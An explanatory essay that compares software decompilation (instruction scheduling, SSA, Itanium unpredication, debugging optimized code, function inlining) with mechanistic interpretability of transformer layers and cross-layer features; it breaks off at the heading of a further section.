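# Software decompilation and neural network computations that cross layer boundaries

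## Compiled programs, decompilers and layered networks

A decompiler turns machine code back into readable, source-like code. Security analysts use decompilers to study malware, find vulnerabilities and repair old software whose source code is lost. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, has a similar aim. Its researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs from the numbers inside it. Analysts in both fields start with something that a machine can run but a person cannot read, and its layout is a poor guide to which parts work together. A compiler moves, copies and merges code as it produces the binary. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, one computation can spread over several layers, and one layer can contain parts of many computations.

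### From source to binary and back

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, divide this work into preprocessing, translation into an intermediate representation (a simplified language internal to the compiler), optimisation, code generation and linking. The compiler only has to preserve semantic equivalence, which means that the output must behave identically to the source on every input. It can discard information that the processor does not need. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on decompiling with neural networks, lists variables, types and identifier names among the information lost, and Abusabha and Hwang add function boundaries and control structures such as loops.

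Take a short function in C:

```c
int cap(int price, int count, int limit) {
    int total = price * count;
    if (total > limit)
        total = limit;
    return total;
}
```

A simple compiler could turn it into six instructions:

```
      mov   eax, edi
      imul  eax, esi
      cmp   eax, edx
      jle   done
      mov   eax, edx
done: ret
```

The three-letter names are registers, the processor's few built-in storage slots. The inputs are passed in `edi`, `esi` and `edx`, and the result is returned in `eax`. The original names are gone, and the `if` remains only as a jump (`jle`) that skips one instruction when the product does not exceed the limit.

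Decompilation is the reverse of compilation. Maurice Halstead's work on the D-Neliac decompiler dates from the 1960s. Most traditional tools still follow a staged design developed in the 1990s, when Cristina Cifuentes and colleagues borrowed the compiler's division into front, middle and back ends.

A decompiler first disassembles the program, converting raw bytes into instructions like those above. A mistake about where one instruction ends and the next begins spreads to every later stage. The decompiler then usually lifts the instructions into its own intermediate representation, so that later analyses do not depend on which processor the program was built for. Examples include P-code in the open-source decompiler Ghidra and Microcode in the commercial decompiler Hex-Rays.

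Next, the decompiler recovers the control-flow graph. Its nodes are basic blocks, and its edges are the possible transfers of control between them. A basic block is a sequence of instructions that execution enters only at the start and leaves only at the end. The example has three blocks: the first four instructions, the lone `mov` after them, and the `ret`. Execution can pass from the first block to either of the others, and from the second only to the third.

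Data-flow analysis then traces where each value comes from and where it goes. The most important relation here is data dependence, which holds between two operations when one writes a location that the other reads or writes, so that their order matters. The comparison depends on the multiplication because `cmp` reads the `eax` value that `imul` has just written. The analysis also finds that the returned value may come from either `imul` or the second `mov`, which is good evidence that both were writing to the same variable. The documentation of angr, an open-source analysis framework with a decompiler, lists several clean-up steps that rely on such tracing, such as removing variables that the code assigns once and uses once, and merging local variables that always hold the same value.

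A decompiler infers types from how the program uses its values. The registers here are 32 bits wide and `jle` is used for signed comparisons, so the values are probably ordinary signed integers. Pointers and compound data structures require more inference from patterns of memory access, and compiler optimisation makes that inference less reliable.

Last comes structuring, in which the decompiler matches shapes in the control-flow graph to constructs such as `if` and `while`. A diamond of four blocks commonly corresponds to an `if` with an `else`, as Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, explain; the triangle in the example is an `if` without one. The result would look something like this:

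```c
int sub_1(int a0, int a1, int a2) {
    int v = a0 * a1;
    if (v > a2)
        v = a2;
    return v;
}
```

The decompiled code is correct but lacks meaningful names, so the analyst still has to guess that the function caps a bill. Even a very strict standard of correctness would not change that. Decompetition, a system for human-guided decompilation that Abusabha and Hwang describe, counts a decompilation as perfect when the recovered source compiles to the same bytes as the original, and source with all its variables renamed can pass.

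The example is also unrealistically simple. Basque and colleagues argue that structuring would be easy if compilers only translated C statement by statement. They give a function, based on the Linux kernel's job scheduler, whose source calls `refresh_jobs` in one place. With ordinary optimisation on, GCC emits that call twice, because a second copy lets one path through the code skip a test. All the existing decompilers the team tried printed both copies, so a reader who trusted the layout would wrongly conclude that the programmer had written two calls.

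### Layers in a transformer

A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, a list of numbers with fixed length $d$. The vectors then pass through the layers in a fixed order. A standard layer consists of an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at others. The more closely a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the head copies to the query's position. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a non-linear function to every entry (the original transformer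 sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies by another matrix to get back to length $d$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

Neither part overwrites the vector it reads. Each computes an update and adds it. The running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made it central to the study of these networks. Writing $h_0$ for the input vectors and $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues give

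$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

where $h'_k$ is the stream halfway through layer $k$, after attention and before the MLP.

Because the formula is a sum, the vector after layer 8 does not show which layer supplied which part of it. A layer can also use the output of earlier layers, not only the one immediately before it. Whatever layer 2 added is still in the stream at layer 8, unless a layer in between has added something that cancels it.

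The stream is usually thought to hold features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually taken to be a direction in activation space, the space of all vectors that could occur at a given place in the network. The further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. There appear to be far more features than dimensions. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, so the superposition hypothesis holds that networks use nearly perpendicular ones, which causes a little interference between features. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to unrelated features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

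Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are two tools for finding features in a network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's activations. An SAE rewrites one layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers commonly fit either tool to a single layer.

### How far the analogy goes

Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022, set the two fields side by side:

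| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The parameters are the numbers set during training, mainly the entries of the matrices above. In this picture, the parameters are the program and the architecture is the unusual machine that runs it.

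Olah draws an argument as well as a vocabulary from the table. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with their dimension, so nobody can understand the network by examining its behaviour case by case. The same is true of an operating system, yet people understand operating systems because the code is a finite description of all that behaviour. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but reading either description requires knowing what the operations act on. A reader can't understand a line such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for. Similarly, a parameter only describes how one activation affects another, so a reader can't interpret it without knowing what both activations mean.

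This is why Olah puts so much weight on the last row, ranking variables ahead even of modularity. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but the note describes a program whose memory was not divided into variables as "terrifying". Binaries help somewhat, because processor instructions act on whole bytes, which encourages an orderly memory layout. Similarly, the non-linear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, though many do not. The residual stream has no such operation, so a feature there may point in any direction.

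The third row of the table pairs a program's memory with the activations at a layer. Memory persists while a program runs, and reverse engineers wouldn't treat a snapshot of its contents after the four-hundredth instruction as a component of the program. If the pairing is right, the activations after layer 6 are also a snapshot. The table lists variables as something to look for, but it doesn't specify whether to look for them one layer at a time.

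Six months later Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, wrote up a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022). Nanda had assumed that reverse engineers aimed to turn a whole binary back into source code. Yona said that this is extremely hard and rarely the goal. Program files range from a few megabytes to hundreds, and the skill is in finding the small part that matters and translating as little as possible.

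Yona's methods are mostly shortcuts. For example, Photoshop opens a pop-up window when someone enters a wrong serial number. To get past this check, an analyst can set a breakpoint, a forced pause, at every place where the program opens such a window, enter a wrong number, and trace the function calls that led to the breakpoint that triggers. Similarly, if image-loading routines call a block of code full of floating-point multiplication, the block is very likely decompressing an image, because few other jobs need that kind of arithmetic. Yona also advised thinking in C rather than assembly, since the compiler adds a great deal of complexity unrelated to the program's purpose.

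Nanda found the mindset familiar but saw one large difference. A reverse engineer seldom has to discover how a program represents its inputs, because images and text come in standard formats, whereas finding the representations is most of the work in understanding a network. Olah's point about variables is the same, and it is a reason to doubt that Yona's shortcuts will carry over directly. The Photoshop trick works because a program has to call a system function with a known name to open a window, but a network's middle layers have no such labelled landmark. By July 2025, Nanda was running the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and no longer expected the field to reverse-engineer models completely, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Nanda.

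In the comments on the post, Florian Magin, who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering at a research institute, objected that the conversation had left out the tools. Experts can skim and guess only because engineers have spent decades building software that does the initial analysis. The main industry tools all run an "auto analysis" when they open a file. This can take hours on a large binary, and it builds the control-flow graph, the data-flow graphs and a first guess at types before a human looks at anything. Magin therefore thought the lessons of automated analysis were more important than those of manual skill, though he admitted a personal bias. His objection seems right about Yona's examples at least, since reading a chain of function calls requires the functions to have been located first.

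Magin also guessed that the later stages of decompilation might be useful for neural networks. Early stages such as disassembly have little to offer, because a network already comes as a graph of operations. In the later stages, the decompiler searches the graph for familiar patterns and replaces each with a single named node, as when it recognises a group of instructions as the standard routine for copying a string. Magin added that compilers typically do not inline functions (replace a call with a copy of the called function's body), but that networks probably will not keep their functions separate in this way. This understates how much compilers inline. Abusabha and Hwang give inlining as their example of what a modern compiler's optimisation stage does, and they review tools built specifically to find inlined functions.

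### One value, two layers

Suppose a network represents the property "this sentence is a question" by a direction $v$ in the residual stream. The MLP in layer 4 adds $0.6v$, the MLP in layer 6 adds $0.4v$, and a neuron in layer 8 responds only when the total along $v$ exceeds 0.8. The neuron responds because the total is 1.0, and neither contribution would have been enough alone. The network therefore uses a sum that no single layer computed, and someone who studies only layer 4 or only layer 6 finds just a weak question detector.

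The numbers are consistent with two explanations. Layer 6 may have computed its share from the same earlier information that layer 4 used, without using layer 4's output. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) points out that because the stream is a sum, two layers can act as "almost parallel branches" of one step, and that this might be quite natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps. This is called cross-layer superposition: several layers jointly build the same feature, with no intermediate result passed between them. Alternatively, layer 6 may have read the 0.6 as a provisional result, checked it against other evidence and increased it. That would be a multi-step circuit, in which a later layer reads and transforms a distinct result made by an earlier one.

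The stream after layer 6 is the same in both cases, so examining it will not distinguish them, but deleting layer 4's contribution could. If layer 6 still adds its 0.4, the layers were working in parallel; if it adds nothing, they were working in sequence. Real features may not be so clear-cut. *fmxcoders*, a paper on dictionaries that span several layers, lists three ways a feature can come to occupy more than one layer: it emerges through stages of inference, it persists in the residual stream, or parallel MLPs build it jointly.

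Reverse engineers routinely see one computation spread across separated instructions. To compute `a*b + c*d`, a compiler may put one multiplication at instruction 4 and the other at instruction 6, with an unrelated instruction between them. Reverse engineers don't treat the gap as a boundary in the program's meaning, because the data dependences show that both products feed one sum. In a neural network, layer order rules out some dependences, since in a single pass layer 6 can use what layer 4 wrote but not the reverse. But a layer determines when an operation runs and need not correspond to a unit of meaning. Researchers disagree about what to use as the unit instead, or whether to replace the layer at all. Some still analyze one layer at a time, some fit features that span several layers, some decompose the weights rather than the activations, and some doubt that a trained network has anything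 like source code to recover.

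## Instruction scheduling: recovering order from dependence

A processor can execute several instructions at once, as long as none of them needs a result that another is still computing. Memory is a common bottleneck because fetching a value can take many times longer than adding two numbers. Compilers therefore use instruction scheduling, reordering instructions to keep the processor busy without changing the program's result. Typically, a compiler starts a load from memory early and puts unrelated instructions between it and the first instruction that needs the value.

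Compilers differ in how they order instructions. *The Unseen Delta* (2026), which compares code generated by GCC and Clang, includes a benchmark in which the two compilers order the same source differently. Clang moves a floating-point multiplication above a branch, so the multiplication starts before the processor has determined whether the program will need the product.

A decompiler usually can't tell which order the programmer wrote statements in. For example, `a = x + 1; b = y * 2;` can compile to the same binary as the same two statements in reverse order. Snavely, Debray and Andrews (2005) accept this limit in *Unpredication, Unscheduling, Unspeculation*. Their tool is designed to produce a program that is semantically equivalent to the original and has a simpler structure than the binary.

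### Dependence and static single assignment

A data dependence fixes the order of two operations, but only a write followed by a read passes a value along. When the second operation is a write, the two merely use the same storage for different values. Take four instructions:

```
r1 = load a
r2 = r1 + 1
r1 = load b
r3 = r1 * 2
```

No two of these lines can change places. The third line can't move above the second, for example, because it would destroy the value that the second line reads. But the conflict exists only because the compiler used `r1` twice. Static single assignment form (SSA), which many compilers and decompilers use internally, removes such conflicts by giving every assigned value its own name:

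```
r1.1 = load a
r2.1 = r1.1 + 1
r1.2 = load b
r3.1 = r1.2 * 2
```

The code now consists of two independent chains of two instructions each. Within each chain, the second instruction uses the first one's result and must come after it. The chains can be interleaved in six ways, all with the same result, so a decompiler can choose whichever order is easiest to read. It can also fold each chain into a single expression, `a + 1` and `b * 2`.

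SSA needs one addition to handle branches. In the bill-capping function from the previous section, the returned value is either the product or the limit, depending on the path taken. SSA names the product $v_1$ and the limit $v_2$, and adds a third value where the paths meet, written $v_3 = \phi(v_1, v_2)$. The $\phi$ selects $v_1$ or $v_2$ according to which path the program took.

Renaming works well for registers but not for memory, because two instructions may reach the same location through different pointers. *Unspeculation* (Snavely et al., 2003), a technical report, gives two rules for showing that two memory references don't conflict. They can't conflict if they use different offsets from the same base register and nothing changes that register in between. They also can't conflict if they point into separate regions, such as the stack and the global data. A compiler doesn't know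 how far apart those regions will be, so it can't generate code that computes an address in one from a pointer into the other. Where neither rule applies, the tool assumes a dependence and keeps the instructions in their original order.

### Predicated instructions

The 2005 paper deals with programs for Intel's Itanium, a discontinued processor line that left much of the scheduling to the compiler. Every Itanium instruction names one of 64 one-bit predicate registers and takes effect only if that register holds 1. Register `p0` always holds 1, so instructions that name it always take effect. Compilers use the other predicates to eliminate branches, which can leave the processor idle while it fetches instructions from the new location.

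Suppose a program sets `z` to 1 if `x` and `y` are both zero, to 2 if only `x` is zero, and to 3 otherwise. In C this is one `if` nested inside another. On Itanium it can become five instructions without a single jump. In simplified notation, with predicates in square brackets, they are:

```
     P, Q = (x == 0)
[P]  R, S = (y == 0)
[R]  z = 1
[S]  z = 2
[Q]  z = 3
```

The first comparison sets `P` to 1 and `Q` to 0 if `x` is zero, and the reverse if it isn't. The second clears `R` and `S`, then sets one of them to 1 if `P` is 1.

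Putting a branch in front of every predicated instruction correctly restores ordinary control flow, but it produces a large graph full of paths that the program can never take, such as one on which `P` and `Q` are both true. Snavely and colleagues therefore first work out how the predicates relate. Two predicates are complementary if exactly one of them is true at any time, like `P` and `Q`. One predicate dominates another if the second can be true only when the first is, as `P` dominates `R` and `S`. Dominance corresponds to nesting in the source. The analysis follows these relations through the control-flow graph. Where paths meet, it keeps only the relations that hold on every path.

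The relations define a predicate group, the longest possible run of consecutive predicated instructions in one basic block in which any two predicates are identical, complementary, or both dominated by a third. In the example, `P` dominates both `R` and `S`, so the last four instructions form one group that divides between `P` and `Q`. The tool puts the three instructions under `P` in a "then" block and the one under `Q` in an "else" block, then repeats the process inside each block. The result has the same structure as the nested `if` in the source.

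### Unscheduling

Unpredication works only if related instructions are next to each other, and scheduling separates them. The paper illustrates this with three instructions:

```
[p6]  r1 = r2
[p6]  r2 = r2 + 8
[p7]  r3 = 8 - r1
```

The tool doesn't need to know how `p6` and `p7` relate to see two conditional steps here, one with two instructions and one with a single instruction. A scheduler might reorder the code like this:

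```
G1:  [p6]  r1 = r2
G2:  [p7]  r3 = 8 - r1
G3:  [p6]  r2 = r2 + 8
```

There are now three predicate groups, G1 to G3, so direct translation gives three tests in a row and eight paths through the code. Only four of those paths are possible, because `p6` has the same value at the first and third tests.

Unscheduling tries to bring G1 and G3 back together. Two groups may merge if every predicate in one is related to every predicate in the other and one group can move next to the other without breaking a dependence. A group can pass its neighbour only when no instruction in either group depends on an instruction in the other. Each group can therefore move only as far as the nearest group it depends on or the edge of the basic block.

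The tool first scans forward from each group, searching the later part of that group's range for another group to merge with. G1 cannot move below G2 to join G3, because G1 writes `r1` and G2 reads it. The tool then scans backward from each group. G3 reads and writes only `r2`, while G2 reads `r1` and writes `r3`, so G3 can move above G2 and join G1. This restores the original three lines and reduces the number of paths from eight to four. The tool needs both scans because sometimes, as here, only one of the two groups can move.

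This reordering is safe. All the instructions are in one basic block, so if any of them is reached, all of them are. Swapping two neighbouring groups with no dependence between them can't change what either computes, and any longer move is a series of such swaps. Predicates make the test a little more permissive. Two instructions whose predicates can never both be true don't depend on each other, even if they write the same register, because at most one of them takes effect.

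The rule guarantees the same behaviour but not recovery of the original source. Snavely and colleagues point out that unscheduling may group pieces of code that were separate in the original program. For example, if a programmer tested the same condition twice, with unrelated work in between, the tool may merge the two tests.

### Removing speculative loads

Unscheduling moves code only within a basic block. Itanium compilers also move loads upwards across branches, which is riskier. For example, a loop over a linked list checks that a pointer isn't null before loading from it. If the compiler moves the load above the check, the load may fail on an address the original program would never have accessed.

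Itanium handles this with speculative loads. When one fails, the processor sets a marker bit on the destination register instead of raising an error, and any later instruction that uses the register passes the marker on. Where the program needs the value, a check instruction tests for the marker and, if it is set, jumps to recovery code that repeats the work with an ordinary load.

To undo this, the tool moves the speculative load and every instruction that depends on it down to just before the check. One check can cover several loads, and one load can have several checks, so the tool handles connected loads and checks as a unit. It moves none of the unit's instructions if the instructions to be moved to a check would differ between the paths leading to it.

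The check and the recovery code are still there, and the tool deletes them only if it can prove that they make no difference. *Unspeculation* works through this case:

```
         r1 = load.s [r2]
         r2 = r2 + 4
         r3 = r1 + 1
         chk.s r3, recover
         ...
recover: r2 = r2 - 4
         r1 = load [r2]
         r2 = r2 + 4
         r3 = r1 + 1
```

Let $a$ be the value of `r2` at the start and $\mathrm{mem}(a)$ the value stored at that address. If the load succeeds, the code ends with $r_1 = \mathrm{mem}(a)$, $r_2 = a + 4$ and $r_3 = \mathrm{mem}(a) + 1$. If it fails, the recovery code first restores `r2` to $a$, then loads from $a$ and repeats the two additions, so it ends with the same three values.

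The tool automates this comparison by looking for a counterexample. It builds the formula

$$\Phi = \exists S\,[\Psi_p \wedge \Psi_f \wedge \Delta],$$

where $S$ is the set of starting register values, $\Psi_p$ and $\Psi_f$ describe the final values when the load passes and fails, and $\Delta$ states that at least one register ends up different. A constraint solver then tries to satisfy the formula. If it proves that no starting values can, the two paths are equivalent. The tool also requires every speculative load to have a matching ordinary load from the same address in the recovery code. An invalid address will then still cause the error it would have caused before. If both conditions hold, the tool turns the speculative load into an ordinary one and deletes the check, which normally leaves the recovery code unreachable.

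The tool abandons the attempt when it can't complete the proof, for instance if either path contains a branch it can't remove or an instruction it can't model. It still removed about 75% of speculative loads on average across seven benchmark programs, and 92% in the largest. The resulting programs ran about 5% slower, as expected after undoing an optimization.

### Results on nine programs

Snavely and colleagues tested the full method on nine SPEC benchmark programs, which they compiled with Intel's compiler at a high optimization level. The table gives the average reduction in control-flow graph size compared with putting a branch before every predicated instruction.

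| Steps applied | Basic blocks | Edges | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredication | 5.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Unpredication and unscheduling | 13.9% | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| All three, including unspeculation | 18.9% | 14.7% | 5.6% |

Unpredication alone achieves little because the scheduler has already scattered the instructions, leaving most groups small. Adding unscheduling more than doubles the reduction in blocks, so moving instructions back together matters more here than analyzing them in place.

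These are modest gains over a baseline that inflates the graph. They are also measured by size, which is at best a proxy for how easy a program is to understand, and the team didn't test the output on human readers. Still, the tool makes a change only when it can show that the change is safe.

The problem persists after Itanium. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026), a paper on measuring how much of a program its tests exercise, notes that compilers still replace branches with conditional instructions, and that they also invert conditions and merge blocks. As a result, the mapping from executed instructions to source branches may be too unreliable to serve as audit evidence.

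### Debuggers and missing variables

A debugger tries to solve an easier version of the decompiler's problem, because it has the source code and the compiler's debug information, which records where each variable is stored and which source line each instruction came from. Even so, it can show the wrong value for a variable, or none at all, when the program was compiled with optimization.

John Hennessy studied the problem in 1982. Copperman and McDowell (1992), in *A Further Note on Hennessy's "Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code"*, reproduce one of the examples:

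| Source order | Optimized order |
|---|---|
| `F = D` | `D = B` |
| `A = B + C` | `A = B + C` |
| `D = B` | `F = E` |
| `F = E` | |

The compiler has dropped `F = D`, because `F = E` overwrites `F` before anything reads it, and has moved `D = B` to the top. Suppose the program pauses just before `A = B + C`. According to the source, `F` and `D` should both hold the old value of `D`. Instead, `D` already holds its new value, and `F` still holds the value it had before the dropped assignment. Hennessy called such variables noncurrent and gave algorithms to detect them and sometimes to recover the expected value.

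Those algorithms assumed that optimized code assigns to a variable at most once in a basic block, which was reasonable when compilers kept variables in memory. By 1992 processors had enough registers for compilers to keep several successive values of one variable. Copperman and McDowell show that if the program reads `F` between the two assignments to it, the optimized code performs both assignments, and `F` is correct at the pause. Hennessy's method still reports `F` as noncurrent.

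A variable can also disappear when the compiler reuses its register. Adl-Tabatabai (1992), in *Nonresident and Endangered Variables*, measured both problems on three SPEC programs and twelve numerical routines, counting every machine instruction as a place where a user might stop the program. Out-of-order operations made at least one variable's value wrong or doubtful at roughly 9% to 21% of those places. Missing variables were significantly more common.

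Some variables that appear to be missing are still recoverable. Stinnett and Kell (2024) explain in *Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information* that the message "variable optimised out" often means only that the debug information is missing. In one example, full information could describe a variable in four successive ways within one function. The variable starts in a register, is then stored nowhere but equals a quarter of the difference between two other registers, returns to a register, and ends up on the stack. In another example, a program computes `b = x + 2` and then reuses the storage that held `x`. A debugger could still report `x` as `b - 2` as long as `b` is available.

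A probe that reads a value from a neural network layer's activations may be doing the same kind of reconstruction. Its success shows that the activations determine the value, but not whether the network stores or uses it there.

Sometimes the compiler removes the whole computation a variable belonged to. Stinnett and Kell, in *Testing debug info of optimised programs*, compile an eight-line function that adds `x + 4 + n` to a total `n` times, where `x` is `2n`. Clang replaces the loop with a few instructions that compute $n(3n+4)$, so the loop counter has no counterpart in the binary. The total `y` is unavailable for 4 of the 17 instructions, and 6 of the 17 point to the wrong source line.

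Estimates of how much information survives vary widely. *Debugging Debugging Information using Dynamic Call Trees* (Stinnett and Kell, 2026) compares two, both for recent versions of Clang and GCC. *Where Did My Variable Go?* (Assaiante et al., 2022) found that at the higher optimization levels, local variables were available on average 15% to 25% as often as the theoretical maximum. Stinnett and Kell's figure was 50% to 67% for the median variable. The earlier study measured against an unoptimized build, which lists a variable as available even before the program has given it a value. Stinnett and Kell count only the lines on which the variable has a defined value, which seems fairer.

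*Towards Threading the Needle of Debuggable Optimized Binaries* (Assaiante and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the computer-generated programs used in earlier studies give different results from real ones. The team posted follow-up tests on real programs with *Constructing Debug-Friendly Optimization Pipelines from Individual Pass Evaluation*. In these tests, a programmer debugging a build made at Clang's second optimization level could step through 61% of the lines available in an unoptimized build. Variable availability was 78% of the unoptimized figure.

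The team also switched off Clang's optimizations one at a time. At the second optimization level, disabling inlining improved their combined score by 12.5%, while disabling a step that moves instructions closer to where their results are needed improved it by 2.9%. Much of the harm from inlining is indirect, since it gives later optimizations more code to work on. Still, the comparison suggests that moving code is a smaller obstacle than copying it across function boundaries.

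*RFC: Dynamic Debugging for C++*, a proposal for the LLVM compiler project, would get around the problem by compiling an unoptimized version of the program alongside the optimized one and switching to the unoptimized version whenever a user sets a breakpoint. A decompiler has no unoptimized version to switch to, and for a trained network no such version ever existed.

### Slack in a layered network

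An operation's slack is the range of positions in which it could run without changing the result. In the unscheduling example, G3 has a slack of two positions because it could run before or after G2, while G1 has only one.

The same idea applies to a transformer if each layer counts as one step. Suppose an operation needs inputs that are complete after layer $p$, and its result is first used in layer $q$. The operation can run in any of the $q-p-1$ layers from $p+1$ to $q-1$. If the inputs are ready after layer 3 and the result is first used in layer 9, the operation can run in layer 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. Two operations that must run in a fixed order within that gap, each in its own layer, have ten possible placements. Two networks could therefore compute the same thing through the same steps but run those steps in different layers.

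A network can also divide an operation among layers. Leaving out constant terms, the output of an MLP with $m$ neurons is a sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x).$$

Here $w_i$ contains the weights with which neuron $i$ reads the stream, $\sigma$ is the non-linear function, and $a_i$ is the vector that the neuron writes when active. An operation that takes twenty neurons could have all twenty in layer 5, or four in each of layers 4 to 8. Each neuron adds its part to the residual stream, so layer 9 receives the same total in both cases. Ignoring the rescaling between layers, this works exactly if every $w_i \cdot x$ stays the same throughout, meaning nothing written in the meantime changes what these neurons read. Instruction scheduling has no close equivalent to this splitting, because a scheduler moves each instruction whole.

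Regrouping the pieces would require a version of the legal-move rule. In the question detector from the previous section, layer 4 adds $0.6v$ and layer 6 adds $0.4v$. If both layers work from inputs that were ready after layer 3, and nothing between them reads $v$, an analyst can move layer 6's share to layer 4 and treat the two as one operation. But if layer 5 reads $v$ and responds to its strength, moving layer 6's share to layer 4 would change the strength layer 5 receives from 0.6 to 1.0, and moving layer 4's share to layer 6 would change it to zero. In that case the shares have to stay separate, even though they write the same feature. The same question arises for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers at once.

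To apply the rule, the analyst has to know which features each part of the network reads and writes. A decompiler can look up the equivalent information because each instruction names its registers. The residual stream resembles SSA in that no layer overwrites another's contribution, and each remains a separate term in the sum. But a later layer reads the whole sum, and its weights are rarely exactly zero. If every non-zero weight counted as a dependence, almost every layer would depend on every earlier one, and almost nothing could be reordered. The analyst therefore needs a list of features and a way to decide which connections between them are strong enough to matter.

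Experiments can help with the second part. An analyst can remove one feature and see whether another changes, as in the deletion test for layers 4 and 6. This measures dependence only for the inputs the analyst tries, whereas the proof for speculative loads covers every possible starting value. A layer might ignore a feature in ordinary text but rely on it in computer code. If the analyst assumes a dependence that doesn't exist, a single operation stays scattered over several layers, and if the analyst misses a real one, the regrouped description merges steps that the network performs separately.

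## Inlining: finding functions that have lost their boundaries

Instruction scheduling reorders operations but mostly leaves them in the function where the programmer wrote them. Inlining copies a function's body into its caller, which removes the boundary between the two and saves the overhead of the call. The larger benefit, as Jia, Fan and colleagues explain in *1-to-1 or 1-to-n?* (2021), is that the compiler can then optimize the copied code together with the code around it. This optimization also makes the copy hard to recognize.

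### Two copies of one function

Here is a small function with a mode argument, and two functions that call it:

```c
int timeout(int t, int mode) {
    if (mode == 1)
        t = t * 60;
    return t + 5;
}

int job_limit(int m)   { return timeout(m, 1) + 10; }
int retry_limit(int s) { return timeout(s, 0) * 2; }
```

After copying the body of `timeout` into both callers, a compiler could reduce them to this:

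```
job_limit:    imul  eax, edi, 60
              add   eax, 15
              ret

retry_limit:  lea   eax, [rdi + rdi + 10]
              ret
```

`job_limit` always passes 1, so the test in its copy always succeeds. The compiler deletes the test, keeps the multiplication by 60, and combines the 5 from `timeout` with the caller's 10. `retry_limit` always passes 0, so the compiler deletes both the test and the multiplication. It computes the remaining $2(s+5)$ as $2s+10$ with `lea`, an address instruction that compilers also use for arithmetic.

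The two results share no instruction except `ret`, and neither contains the number 5. A decompiler would print `a0 * 60 + 15` and `a0 * 2 + 10`. Both are correct, but nothing in them suggests that the programmer wrote a shared function.

### How often compilers inline

*A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) describes how LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, decides separately for each call whether to inline it. LLVM estimates a score from the instructions in the called function and inlines the call if the score is below a threshold. The starting threshold is 225 at the first and second optimization levels (O1 and O2) and 250 at the third (O3). It drops to 50 when the user asks for small code (Os) and to 5 for the smallest code (Oz).

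LLVM almost always inlines a function that is private to its source file and has only one remaining call, because the estimated cost of inlining it starts at −15,000. The compiler can then delete the separate copy, so the program needn't grow. GCC has a similar rule, and Jia and colleagues found a case where it had put a function of 19,083 lines inside one that originally had fewer than ten.

The two teams measured inlining differently. Jia and colleagues counted the functions in a binary that contain code from more than one source function. Their column below covers 51 GNU packages from an existing benchmark, built with nine versions of GCC and Clang for eight processor architectures. Abusabha and colleagues measured the share of functions that Clang had inlined at least once, averaged over their binaries.

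| Optimization level | Binary functions containing inlined code (Jia and colleagues) | Functions inlined somewhere (Abusabha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| O0 (none) | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| O1 | 18.4% | 32.9% |
| O2 | 26.4% | 32.8% |
| O3 | 39.3% | 32.7% |
| Os (small code) | – | 27.4% |
| Oz (smallest code) | – | 20.5% |

The O1 figures probably differ because the older Clang versions in the first study inlined a function at O1 only where the programmer explicitly required it. Inlining required in this way also explains why the O0 figures aren't zero.

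In a release build of the Chromium browser, 57.9% of binary functions contained inlined code. The share passed 70% in Coreutils, a set of standard command-line programs, when Jia and colleagues combined the O3 optimization level with link-time optimization, which lets the compiler inline across source files. Inlining can also be nested, and about 30% of the functions with inlined code contained code from at least two levels down the chain of calls.

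These figures contradict Magin's remark that compilers typically avoid inlining to save space. The remark holds for unoptimized builds, but optimized builds inline a large minority of functions, and sometimes most of them. Clang inlined a fifth of functions even when set to make the code as small as possible, so the argument about space is weak too. Magin is still partly right about what the analyst starts with, because many functions survive intact in an ordinary build, and compilers don't inline calls whose target is known only at run time.

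Abusabha and colleagues found that Clang, compiling Coreutils at O3, inlined 1,183 of 2,070 functions but eliminated only 997 of them. The other 186 also remained as separate functions, usually because code in another file might call them. An analyst who finds one of these functions can use it as a template for locating its inlined copies.

### What inlining does to similarity search

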